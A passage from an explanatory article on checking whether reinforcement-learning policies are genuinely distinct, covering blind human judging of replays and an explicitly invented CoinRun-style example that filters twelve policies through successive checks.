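People watching replays can recognise differences that nobody thought to measure, but they may also see what they expect. Fu and colleagues report the number of "visually distinct" policies in several comparisons and do not mention hiding which method produced each replay. A judge who knows one set comes from the new method may look harder for variety in it.

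In a blind test, someone removes all names and scores from the replays and shows a judge two clips per trial, in random order. The judge says whether the clips come from the same policy, which they do in half of the trials. This requires the judge to distinguish differences between policies from the ordinary variation between two episodes. A judge who guesses gets 15 or more of 20 trials right only 2% of the time.

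A visible difference may still be unimportant, so judges also need to say whether it would matter for the intended use. The test can also give the wrong result. A judge who can recognise a difference in 80% of trials still has a one in five chance of scoring below 15. Judges cannot see forces or energy use, and may miss something that happens once in a hundred games. Since they can only judge what the clips show, some clips should come from distinguishing levels.

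This check is worth leaving until last because it takes human time. At 20 trials per pair, twelve policies form 66 pairs and need 1,320 trials. If only four policies remain by then, there are six pairs, which need 120 trials.

### An invented example with twelve policies

In this invented example, a team uses a diversity bonus to train twelve policies in a platform game like CoinRun. In the training levels, the coin is worth 10 and is always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Ordinary training earns 9.5 on average, so a floor at 90% of that is 8.55.

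| Check | Policies removed | Reason | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum return | 1 | Stays at the start and earns nothing | 11 |
| Fresh seeds | 2 | Earned 9.0 in its first ten levels but averages 6.2 in 500 new ones | 10 |
| Altered actions | 3 and 4 | Play exactly like policy 12 once the team blocks "jump" in mid-air, where the button does nothing | 8 |
| Restarts | None | All twelve restarts run to the right like policy 12 | 8 |
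| Order of objects touched | 5 | Touches the same objects as policy 12, after standing still for ten steps | 7 |
| Distinguishing levels | 6 and 7 | Policy 6 waits for monsters but still runs to the right; policy 7 jumps into lava when the coin has moved | 5 |
| Corrected simulator | 8 | Used to drop through a gap in the floor; after brief retraining with the gap closed, it runs to the right | 4 |
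| Blind judges | 9 | Brushes against crates that policy 10 jumps over, but judges tell the two apart in only 11 of 20 trials | 3 |

The three remaining policies pursue different goals. Policy 10 gets the coin wherever it is, policy 11 stops at the first wall it meets, and policy 12 keeps going right. The twelve original restarts support only policy 12, so the team runs more restarts, with other networks and with the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels. Some of these get the coin like policy 10 and others stop at walls like policy 11, but none jumps into lava as policy 7 does. The team therefore leaves policy 7 off the list, although a few dozen restarts cannot prove that ordinary training would never produce it.

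The team nearly removed Policy 10 early on. This policy reaches coins on high ledges through a long series of exact jumps, so it fell into a pit in most levels when the team replaced 10% of its actions at random. With 1% replaced, it succeeded in most levels, so the team kept it. Requiring success at 10% would have removed a policy that pursues the intended goal.

The team also keeps a record of the removed policies. The developers can use policy 8 to find where to repair the floor, and policy 6 may appeal to a player who would rather wait for monsters than jump over them.
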